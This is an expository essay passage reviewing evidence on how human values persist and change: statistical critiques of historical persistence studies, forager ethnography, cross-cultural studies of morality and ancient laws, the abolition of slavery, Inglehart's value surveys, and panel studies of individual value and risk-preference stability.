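The economist Morgan Kelly has challenged the statistics behind much of this research. Neighbouring towns or ethnic groups have too much in common to count as independent evidence, so a result can look more certain than it is. The same problem affects Enke's thousand societies.

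Suppose a study covers 400 towns in 20 regions of 20 towns each. The past event affected whole regions at a time, and the unexplained differences in trust between towns in the same region correlate at 0.5. The usual formula, which treats all the towns as independent, then understates the variance of the estimate by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5.

The 400 towns provide only about as much information as 38 independent ones, so the standard error should be about 3.2 times as large as it would be if all 400 were independent. Researchers often judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and usually take a value above about 2 as significant. With the larger standard error, a t-statistic of 5 would fall to about 1.5.

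Gradual trends across a map cause a further problem. If trust rises from south to north, and so does the age of the churches, the two will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. Adding more towns does not help, because they will all follow the same two trends.

Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 published studies by replacing their historical variables with spatial noise, random numbers that are similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did. When Kelly instead kept the real history and replaced the modern outcome with noise, the history could still "explain" the noise at high levels of statistical significance. Kelly could predict this problem from the Moran statistic, which measures how closely a study's prediction errors in one place resemble those in nearby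 places.

In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly later applied three basic checks for spatial trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. According to slides for the same project, *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of the 25 studies had reported t-statistics above 3.3, and six above 5.1. By the usual formula, chance alone would produce a value above 5.1 less than once in a million tries. Results that strong would be surprising for events so long ago, and Kelly thinks they may be a symptom of the problem.

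The criticism has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Conley and Kelly (2025), in *The standard errors of persistence*, introduce a new regression procedure and two diagnostic tests for this kind of data. They say the unusually large t-statistics in many persistence studies may come from inadequate controls for spurious correlation. That is a reason to recheck each study, but it doesn't show that the past has no lasting effect.

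One reply is that controls for geography can remove real effects along with false ones. Slave raiding was heavier near some coasts than inland. If it did reduce trust, the distrust should follow a geographic trend too, and a method that subtracts the trend will subtract part of the effect. So the smaller estimates in Kelly's checks could be too small. But the geographic pattern alone can't show how much of the trend comes from the slave trade and how much from other differences between the coast and the interior.

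Researchers can also compare places that are close together, as Voigtländer and Voth did when they matched towns with near neighbours to remove broad trends across Germany. Nunn and Wantchekon looked for the same coastal pattern outside Africa and did not find it, although it should have appeared there too if coasts and distrust were generally linked. Neither method rules out every coincidence, but a false correlation would have to hold up in more than one kind of comparison.

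Studies of migrants answer this objection differently, by comparing people who live in the same places but have different family histories. Bronnenberg and colleagues also studied many products, each with its own pattern of strong and weak states. An accidental match between two trends could explain the results for one brand of coffee more easily than similar results across many products.

The plough study benefits less from this approach. Ten thousand children of immigrants from 50 countries represent only 50 national histories, and many of those countries are neighbours. If Egypt and Syria both have a long history of ploughing and similar views about women's work, interviewing more of their emigrants' children does not make the two countries independent cases. Studying emigrants' children does make local wages and laws a less likely explanation, but something else their families brought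 with them, such as religion, could still account for the difference.

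## What has changed and what has lasted across societies and centuries

How much human values have changed depends on which part of them we mean. Herodotus, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC, tells a story about King Darius of Persia, who asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said they would not do it for any sum. Darius then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead, what they would take to burn the bodies instead, as the Greeks did. They begged him not to say such things. The Greeks and the Callatiae followed different rules, but both wanted to honour their parents.

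People can also share ends but rank them differently. Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought a son should follow what is right even against his father. And people who agree that killing is wrong can disagree about whether the rule protects every human being, only free people, or only members of the tribe. So a society's general ends may last for centuries while its ranking of them, its particular rules and its view of who deserves concern all change.

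### What foragers want

Manheim's claim that values were once simple is mainly about ends and tastes. Anthropologists can't interview people from the Stone Age, but they have lived with many groups of foragers, who get most of their food by hunting and gathering.

Foragers have favourite foods. In 2009, Julia Colette Berbesque and Frank Marlowe reported how Hadza men and women in Tanzania ranked five kinds of food. Both put honey first and tubers last, although tubers are the food they can most reliably find. Men ranked meat second, while women preferred berries. This supports the objection that people still have tastes even when hunger overrides them.

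Foragers also care about more than nutrition when they eat. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Richard Lee bought the biggest ox he could find as a Christmas present for the Ju/'hoansi, or !Kung, of the Kalahari Desert. For days they told him it was a bag of bones. He later learned that they belittle any large kill to keep a successful hunter from thinking of himself as a chief. The Hadza have a taboo that reserves certain cuts of large animals for initiated men, who eat them out of sight of women and children.

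Ornament is far older than farming. At Sungir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, people buried a man and two children with more than 10,000 beads of mammoth ivory, which must have taken thousands of hours to carve. The children were too young to have earned much prestige, so their beads may have expressed grief or marked a high rank they had inherited. Archaeologists can't tell which from the graves.

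### Talk by day and by firelight

In *Embers of society*, Wiessner (2014) compared what the Ju/'hoansi talked about during the day with what they talked about around the fire. Her main evidence was notes she had taken in 1974, for another purpose, on 174 conversations of at least five people each in two camps in Botswana. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reports that 122 of them took place during the day, which leaves 52 at night.

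By day, 34 per cent of conversations were complaints, criticism and gossip, 31 per cent were about practical matters such as hunting plans, and only 6 per cent were stories. By firelight, 81 per cent were stories, 7 per cent were complaints, criticism and gossip, and 4 per cent were about practical matters. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 52 conversations at night.

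In *Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014), Wiessner reports that the stories told by the fire were about past hunts, fights over meat, marriages, affairs, murders and getting lost, as well as traditional myths. People also sang and danced, and healers went into trances to persuade the spirits of the dead to leave the sick alone. Wiessner found that conversations reinforced arranged marriage, equality, land rights and the sharing of food in hard times. They also reinforced *xaro*, a system of exchange in which people promise to help one another when in trouble. People could feel they belonged to communities that included others 120 miles away.

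Between 2011 and 2013, Wiessner recorded 68 stories that people had first told in the 1970s, and the tellers may have changed them over those 40 years. The 1974 notes leave out small conversations, including couples' private ones.

Storytelling matters to other foragers too. According to the website Peaceful Societies, Wiessner also looked at records of 60 hunter-gatherer societies, and they too told stories about the supernatural mainly at night. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* compares the stories of the Agta, a people of the Philippines, with those of other foragers, and finds that many teach cooperation and equality between the sexes. But the researchers chose stories about social norms, so we can't use their sample to estimate what share of forager stories teach these lessons. They also found that the Agta especially wanted to live with skilled storytellers,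 which suggests that people can earn prestige by entertaining others as well as by providing food.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that people with few possessions want only food, fighting and sex. Manheim could still be right that abundance gives people more preferences. A Hadza woman has a few dozen foods to choose from, while a supermarket shopper has thousands, so the shopper probably has more likes and dislikes, but doesn't necessarily value more things for their own sake.

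### Why living foragers are imperfect evidence

Wiessner herself cautioned, "We can't tell about the past from the Bushmen." The Ju/'hoansi of 1974 were modern people, and some of their firelight stories were about trucks breaking down. The anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen argued in 1989 that trade and cattle herding had shaped life in the Kalahari for centuries, and that its foragers lived as they did partly because of poverty and exclusion. Lee disagreed and argued that many of them had lived quite independently until recently.

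Farmers and herders have taken over most of the world's best land, so the foragers whom anthropologists have studied often live in deserts or dense forests. Foragers in richer places could live very differently. The Tlingit of the north-west coast of North America, who lived largely on salmon, had nobles and slaves. Whether a researcher concludes that equality is the original human value could therefore depend on whether they know only the egalitarian Ju/'hoansi or only the Tlingit.

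Archaeology can sometimes help check how long a value has lasted. In 2020, Brian Stewart and colleagues reported that ostrich-eggshell beads found in the highlands of Lesotho had come from more than 300 kilometres away, some of them about 33,000 years ago. The Ju/'hoansi have used such beads as gifts in *xaro*, so people may have valued distant friendships for a very long time. But people could also have traded the beads as ordinary goods.

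### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Comparing many societies makes the findings less dependent on the history of any one of them. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations where everyone can gain by working together or by avoiding a damaging fight. Using game theory, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would consider them morally good. Unlike the list in moral foundations theory, theirs has separate categories for family, bravery and property but none for purity.

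They searched ethnographers' writings on 60 societies, chosen to represent the main regions of the world, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. They then coded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. But according to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

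*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended Curry's earlier study with a computer program. The researchers listed words associated with each kind of cooperation, such as "clan" for family and "fealty" for deference. The program counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs from 256 societies, 196 of which were not in the earlier study. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

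| Behaviour | 60 societies, coded by people | The same 60, coded by machine | 196 new societies, coded by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the machine also counted generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15 | 58 | 43 |
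| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The 51 of 60 societies in which Curry and colleagues did not find fairness may still have valued it, because the researchers counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. They found plenty of praise for sharing in general, but often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers. A value's absence from the records is also weak evidence that a society lacked it, because the researchers found more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about (a correlation of 0.43).

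The nearly perfect score for approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an ethnographer's mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval. Under the theory, people can also condemn a cooperative act when it damages a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. This allowance is sensible, but it lets the theory's defenders explain many apparent exceptions.

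The program's results need more caution because it produced many false positives. In a test on 2,436 paragraphs about the original 60 societies, human coders had found approval of helping family in 138. The program flagged 579, only 110 of which were among those 138. Alfano and colleagues argue that moral words are about equally common in the original and new societies, so the program probably overstates the figures for both groups by a similar amount, and the true figures should be similar too. This argument is more convincing for property, where the program and the human coders roughly agree, than for fairness, which the program found in almost four times as many of the original societies as the coders did.

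Word counts also don't capture what a passage means. One passage tagged for fairness describes Greek villagers who drew lots because they believed that nobody, not even a brother, could act fairly against his own interests. Alfano and colleagues also cite Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and !Kung who placed no value on fighting and whose heroes were healers. The researchers interpret such cases as conflicts between values. That fits the cattle raid, where bravery outweighed property, but the !Kung seem to have cared less about one of the seven values.

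### What a list of shared values leaves out

The seven behaviours don't cover all of morality. In a published comment on Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that punching a stranger would be wrong in any community. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory treats harm as wrong when it is uncooperative, but not when it is punishment or self-defence. They accepted that it is not yet known whether cooperation can explain all of morality, including its rules about sex.

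Researchers can also study what people wrote down themselves. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* looks for moral categories in traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment, and questions whether current theories capture everything that people outside the West have considered moral. However, a list of forbidden acts may leave out what people admired or took for granted.

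People who agree on a goal can also disagree about the rules. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the paper, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. Both players valued fairness, but each favored the split that gave them more money. The player who had worked more thought a proportional split was fairer, and the other preferred an equal split.

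Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly each society held its values or how it resolved conflicts between them, but their impression was that societies ranked them differently. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others. The duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming in some places, while in others the wish for harmony outweighed it.

Surveys can measure such differences directly. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In every country, more people were willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push someone into its path. But people in different countries differed substantially in how acceptable they found these sacrifices. They were less willing to make them in societies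 where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues could ask everyone the same questions, which researchers can't do with past societies, but people's choices in an imaginary emergency may not predict how they would act in a real one.

### Modern intuitions and ancient laws

Ancient laws provide evidence from people who lived long before the first surveys. Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick reported in 2020 that people today can roughly reproduce the priorities of lawmakers in societies they know nothing about. According to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, participants from the United States and India each rated offences from the Laws of Eshnunna (Mesopotamia, about 3,800 years old), the Tang Code (China, about 1,400 years old) or Pennsylvania's modern criminal code.

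The participants did not see the legal punishments. Some imagined they were lawmakers and set a fine or prison sentence for each offence. As Sznycer and Patrick explain in The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature*, the offences people judged more serious tended to carry heavier punishments in the ancient codes. The match was imperfect but substantial. For example, participants agreed with the Tang lawmakers that killing someone in a fight is worse than gambling.

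Such a match shows agreement on the order of offences, but not on how severe the punishments should be. If a king fined three offences 10, 20 and 30 shekels, and a participant proposed 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect even though the king's fines were ten times as high. The method also misses modern crimes that the ancient codes left out. Unless participants can say that an act should be legal, it also misses ancient offences that modern people wouldn't punish.

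The choice of codes is another limit. Sznycer and Patrick's *Hammurabi in the genome* excludes codes that survive only in fragments and codes with punishments that can't be put on one scale, such as exile and burning. Codes that mostly set fines may come from lawmakers who thought about offences in a more familiar way. Written laws also record what rulers decided, which may not be what most of their subjects believed.

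Sznycer and Patrick think the match comes from a sense of justice that is part of human nature, with general principles everyone shares and details each culture fills in. But people might not need a special sense of justice to agree that killing is worse than gambling, because anyone who wants to stay alive and keep their property could judge offences by how much each would hurt them.

### Whose interests count

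The clearest disagreement was about slaves. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave could pay 20 copper *chin* to avoid a year of penal servitude, while the fine for killing someone in a brawl was 120 *chin*. Modern participants considered the killing of an innocent slave very serious. Similarly, under the Laws of Eshnunna, the owner of an ox known to be dangerous paid 40 shekels of silver if it killed a free man but 15 if it killed a slave.

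The lawmakers in both places recognised that killing is wrong but thought some deaths mattered much less than others. A study that checks only whether a society has a rule against killing would miss this difference.

People today still care more about some victims than others. In several small-scale societies and Western countries, researchers have found moral parochialism, the tendency to judge a wrong less harshly when it happened far away or long ago, or when an authority approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports roughly equal levels in Seoul and Los Angeles. A tendency to care less about distant people may therefore be widespread, even though laws no longer treat slaves as worth less than free people.

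### Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

In 1700, slavery was legal in much of the world, and it had existed for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies. Brazil freed its last slaves in 1888, and Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone differently.

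MacAskill traces the campaign against slavery to a small number of Quakers in Britain's American colonies. At a Quaker meeting in 1738, one of them, Benjamin Lay, took a sword and stabbed a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to show that slave owners had blood on their hands. In 1758, Quakers in Philadelphia began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and Quakers later helped start the British campaign. MacAskill also draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who considers the British movement an accident in important respects. In Brown's account, Britain's conflict with its American colonies led each side to accuse the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to claim moral superiority.

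The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and that Britain turned against it when the Caribbean colonies declined and protecting their sugar no longer benefited industrial capitalists. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years.

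These figures make it hard to believe that Britain abolished slavery because it had become unprofitable, but economic and political conditions may still have contributed in other ways. Britain had newspapers, voluntary associations and a parliament that people could petition, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade. An electoral reform in 1832 reduced the number of members who defended slave owners. A large revolt in Jamaica a few months earlier had also made slavery look dangerous to maintain.

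MacAskill's best comparison is with the Netherlands, which was rich, commercial and fairly tolerant, but had only a weak abolitionist movement and did not free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. This suggests that prosperity was not enough to end slavery. Industrial economies also do not have to rely on free workers, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used millions of forced labourers.

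Enslaved people also opposed slavery, independently of the Quakers. In 1791, those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolution that ended both slavery and French rule there. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. These events suggest that abolition could come about in more than one way, and that a government could reverse it.

An event can have a contingent date and still be very likely in the long run. Suppose a movement against slavery has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each generation, and success is permanent. The chance that slavery ends within n generations is

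1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 65 per cent after ten generations and 88 per cent after twenty. A particular campaign may owe its success to luck, but another would probably succeed later. If the chance in most generations is close to zero, or if governments often bring slavery back, abolition might never last. MacAskill thinks that a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility.

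Later abolitions do little to settle this, because most were not independent of Britain's and so can't be counted as separate tests. For example, British warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850 to stop the slave trade, and Brazil outlawed the trade that year. There is good evidence that slavery could have ended at a different time or in a different way, but much weaker evidence that it could still be legal today.

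The campaign against the slave trade changed whom people thought they owed concern more than it changed their general aims. In 1787, the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion that showed a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The appeal relied on the concern people already had for their brothers to win concern for enslaved people.

### Security in youth

To explain gradual changes in priorities, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed in the 1970s that people give most weight to whatever was scarce when they were growing up. He expected people who grew up with war or hunger to keep putting safety and income first, and those who grew up secure to care more about freedom and self-expression. Like Manheim, Inglehart thought prosperity changes what people pursue, but he expected it to move them in a particular direction.

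Ronald Inglehart's simplest test asked people to choose two of four goals for their country. He called those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices "materialists", and those who chose free speech and giving people more say in government "postmaterialists". In six Western European countries in the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, while the two groups were roughly equal among the youngest.

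Even if people keep the priorities of their youth, a society's values can change as new generations replace old ones. Suppose three generations of equal size are, from oldest to youngest, 10, 25 and 40 per cent postmaterialist, for an average of 25 per cent. When the oldest generation dies and one that is 55 per cent postmaterialist replaces it, the average rises to 40 per cent. Inglehart found that the generations he surveyed in the 1970s did not become steadily more materialist as they aged, which is evidence against the idea that young people were more postmaterialist simply because they were less cautious.

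His questions may have exaggerated the change. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list mentioned rising prices but not unemployment. In the early 1980s, inflation fell in many countries while unemployment rose. Someone whose main worry shifted from prices to losing her job had no way to say so, and might choose free speech instead. The survey would count her as less materialist, although she felt no more secure.

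Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) applied the theory to 65 societies in the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, politics and work. They placed each society on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. People in richer societies tended to be more secular and to care more about self-expression. People in several formerly communist countries moved back towards survival values in the 1990s, when their economies collapsed.

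But even after Inglehart and Baker took economic development into account, countries' values still clustered by their Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past. Catholics and Protestants in the same country, such as the Netherlands, had more similar values than Catholics in different countries, which suggests that schools, media and other national institutions had spread the older religious influence to everyone, whatever their own faith. These comparisons face the same difficulty as other studies of persistence, because countries with the same religious history are often neighbours.

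### Countries moving apart

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries and found that values diverged between 1981 and 2022. If prosperity moves everyone in the same direction, we might have expected values to converge as the world got richer. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Attitudes to homosexuality and to obedience in children were among those that moved apart. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

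This is consistent with the evidence that many societies have become more tolerant. If approval of divorce rises from 30 to 70 per cent in one country and from 20 to 30 per cent in another, both have changed in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 40. Jackson and Medvedev's result is stronger evidence against a single worldwide culture than against Inglehart's theory. However, the theory alone can't explain why countries with similar growth changed at different speeds.

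The early surveys covered few poor countries, so the longest comparisons depend on a small group of countries. People may also understand a question differently in different languages, or hide views that could get them into trouble, for example when asked about homosexuality where it is a crime.

The survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, shows how quickly some attitudes can change. The Policy Institute at King's College London reported that the share of British people who considered homosexuality justifiable rose from 12 per cent in 1981 to 66 per cent in 2022. Inglehart used the new data to compare religion in 49 countries. Between 1981 and 2007, people had become more religious in most of them, but between 2007 and 2019 they became less religious in 43. One of the largest declines was in the United States, which Inglehart had long treated as an exception among rich countries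 because it was so religious.

### The belief that morals are declining

People often believe that moral standards have fallen during their lifetimes. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 questions about moral change from surveys of Americans conducted between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that morality had declined. People in dozens of other countries said the same.

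Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at questions that surveys had repeated over many years, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before and whether others mostly try to be helpful. The answers hardly changed, though they should have become steadily worse if each generation were right that morals are declining. In laboratory games, cooperation between American strangers has risen slightly since the 1950s.

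They suggest that two ordinary biases produce the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and the sting of bad memories fades faster than the pleasure of good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. These biases would also explain why people did not see the same decline in those they knew personally, for whom they don't rely on the news, and why they thought the decline had begun only around the time they were born, before which they have no memories.

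Survey answers could have stayed steady during a real decline if people had lowered their standards at the same rate. This is a greater problem for questions about whether people are "helpful" than for questions about a particular act, such as giving blood. The surveys also concern everyday decency, so whom people tolerate or how much they value obedience could still have changed greatly. For example, a Londoner in 2022 might be no kinder to her neighbours than her grandmother was, but disagree with her about which neighbours should be allowed to marry.

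## How stable preferences and values are over a lifetime

Inglehart's theory assumes that adults mostly keep the priorities of their youth. To test this, researchers have to question the same people again years later, in a panel study.

### Order, average and error

Suppose three friends rate the importance of an exciting life at 6, 5 and 4 out of 7. Ten years later they rate it at 4, 3 and 2. Their average has fallen by two points, but their order is the same. If their later ratings had been 4, 5 and 6, the average would have stayed the same while the order reversed. A panel study therefore has to report both the change in the average and the rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers usually give this stability as a correlation, which is 1 if nobody's relative position changes and about 0 if the first answers don't help to predict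 the later ones.

Answers also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with a change of values, as when someone misreads a question or is in a bad mood. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Errors on one date don't recur on the other, so they make people look less stable than they are. If reliability is the same on both dates and the errors are unrelated,

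observed correlation = reliability × true correlation.

An observed correlation of 0.60 with a reliability of 0.75 therefore implies a true correlation of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that in earlier studies, people's scores on Schwartz's values correlated at 0.75 on average over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. If hardly anyone's values change in six weeks, 0.75 is a fair estimate of the measure's reliability, and dividing 0.56 by it gives a true correlation of about 0.75 over one to two years. If some people's values did change in those six weeks, the measure is more reliable than that and the true correlation is lower.

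### Schwartz's values in panel studies

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second, so people's values seem to have become more stable. On average, power, concern for others and conservation values such as security became more important, and achievement became less important.

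Studies of older adults also find considerable stability. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that most value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at about 50 and less so afterwards. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, found moderate to high rank-order stability even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes it found were small and rarely matched theorists' predictions.

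In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) used seven surveys of the same 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. The average rank-order correlation of their values was 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

That drop is so small that most of the movement between surveys must have been error or passing moods. If all the movement had been real and each change had built on the one before, six steps at 0.53 would have left a correlation of only 0.53⁶, or about 0.02. We can also divide the 12-year correlation by the one between the first two surveys, which were a year apart. As long as reliability stayed the same, it cancels out, and 0.441 / 0.532 = 0.83. The correlation between people's true order and their original one was therefore still about 83 per cent as high after 12 years as it had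 been after one.

The youngest people changed most. The 12-year correlation was 0.34 among Millennials, who were about 21 on average when the study began, and 0.47 among Baby Boomers. Millennials came to care more about security, self-direction and other people's welfare, and less about power and stimulation. Their rating of "an exciting life" fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. But the study had only 106 Millennials, and it measured some values with a single question. It measured power by how important people found "social recognition", which may be why power fell in this study but rose in Vecchione's.

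### Ageing or generation?

Each younger generation in the Dutch study valued hedonism more than the one before, but no generation came to value it more or less over the 12 years. Leijen and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier researchers, who had compared old and young people at a single date, mistook a difference between generations for an effect of ageing. They conclude that adults' values differ mainly by generation.

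Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel and found few differences between people born at different times. They point out that Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original sample, and that people with strong social values may be more willing to stay in a panel. They found that individuals' values kept changing, especially in younger adults, and that concern for all people and for nature grew in relative importance throughout life.

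The two studies also built their value scales differently, but part of the disagreement arises because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth, so more data can't separate the effects of the three. If people born in 1960 cared more about security in 2020 than in 2008, they may have changed because they were 12 years older or because of events in between, such as the financial crisis. People born in 1948 can serve as a comparison, but only if we assume that the crisis affected both groups equally. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used economic growth and unemployment to represent the events of each year, which leaves out terrorism, immigration and everything else that might have made the Dutch feel less safe.

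In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two longer German panels. One has 18 years of data on 1,209 highly educated people who had been active in or sympathetic to the peace movement, and the other has 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. All the groups of values they studied changed up to the age of 40. Concern for others and conservation became more important as people got older, and self-enhancement became less important. However, the general survey measured conservation by asking about a happy partnership and having children, so some of the increase in conservation may reflect people in their thirties starting families rather than becoming more attached to tradition.

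### Questionnaires and choice tasks

Economists usually focus on people's attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing. They often measure these preferences by offering choices for real money, such as between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. If the preferences are fixed, people should make similar choices years later.

In many studies, people's preferences don't stay stable over time. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their choices in experiments were not, and the correlation over time for risk aversion was close to zero. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, reviewed a wider range of evidence and concluded that risk preferences are moderately stable,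 though less so than standard economic models assume.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures of risk preference that 579,114 people had taken at least twice, and sorted the measures into three kinds. The last column of the table shows how closely measures of the same kind agreed.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind |
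|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choice tasks | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Different kinds of measures of risk preference correlated at about 0.1 or less. Poor reliability explains only part of this. Even if stated willingness and choice tasks measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would limit their correlation to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. An observed correlation of 0.1 therefore implies a true correlation of about 0.26. People who call themselves risk-takers may be only slightly more likely than others to pick the riskier lottery.

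Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They looked for a general appetite for risk behind 39 measures, similar to the general factor that psychologists find behind different intelligence tests, and found one that was highly stable over six months. But this factor came from what people said about themselves, and these answers correlated only weakly with the choice tasks the same 1,507 adults completed. The factor may therefore be real without being much help in predicting which lottery someone will choose.

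Questionnaire answers may be stable because people's self-image is stable, so their stability doesn't establish that questionnaires measure true preferences while choice tasks measure mostly noise. A man who decided at 25 that he was cautious can give the same answer every year without checking it against his behaviour. In choice tasks, some people struggle with the probabilities, and the structure of a task can override their usual inclinations. Reported behaviour depends on opportunity and addiction as well as taste. Smoking was the most reliable of all the measures, at 0.91, but this probably reflects addiction more than a taste for risk.

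Choice tasks can also be more reliable than this average. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's choices were highly reliable and "remarkably stable" over time. The choices matched what people reported about their financial decisions but had little connection with other important decisions, so a taste for financial risk may be separate from a taste for risk in, say, mountaineering.

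### What changes people

One reason preferences are only moderately stable may be that experience changes them. In a 2011 paper, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the stock-market returns each person had lived through. People who had lived through poor returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares invested less of their money in them. Malmendier and Nagel allowed for people's age and the year of the survey, so neither ageing nor current market news explains the result. Recent returns mattered most, especially to young people, but returns from decades earlier still had some effect.

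These people were also more pessimistic about future returns, so their experiences may have changed their beliefs as well as their taste for risk. People who had lived through poor returns on bonds were less likely to own bonds, which seems to reflect a belief about bonds more than a general fear of losing money.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) tested whether adults keep revising their attitudes in response to new experiences or vary around a level they settled on earlier. Their test uses each person's answers from three surveys. If a woman's opinion is settled but her answers vary a little, her first answer should predict her third as well as her second does, because both are imperfect measures of the same opinion. If she changed her mind between the first and second surveys, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does.

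Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The results were mixed but fitted settled attitudes better. Most changes in people's answers did not last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour than on private attitudes. This is consistent with the rapid change in British attitudes to homosexuality, which was in the news for decades. However, each person was in the survey for only about four years, so the test could easily miss slow changes.

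Political preferences also show both stability and change. In *Stability and change in New Zealanders' political party support*, Satherley, Osborne and Sibley found that people's support for four parties correlated at 0.58 to 0.84 over two years and 0.51 to 0.77 over five. Support was more stable among people who considered their political beliefs central to who they were.

### The end-of-history illusion

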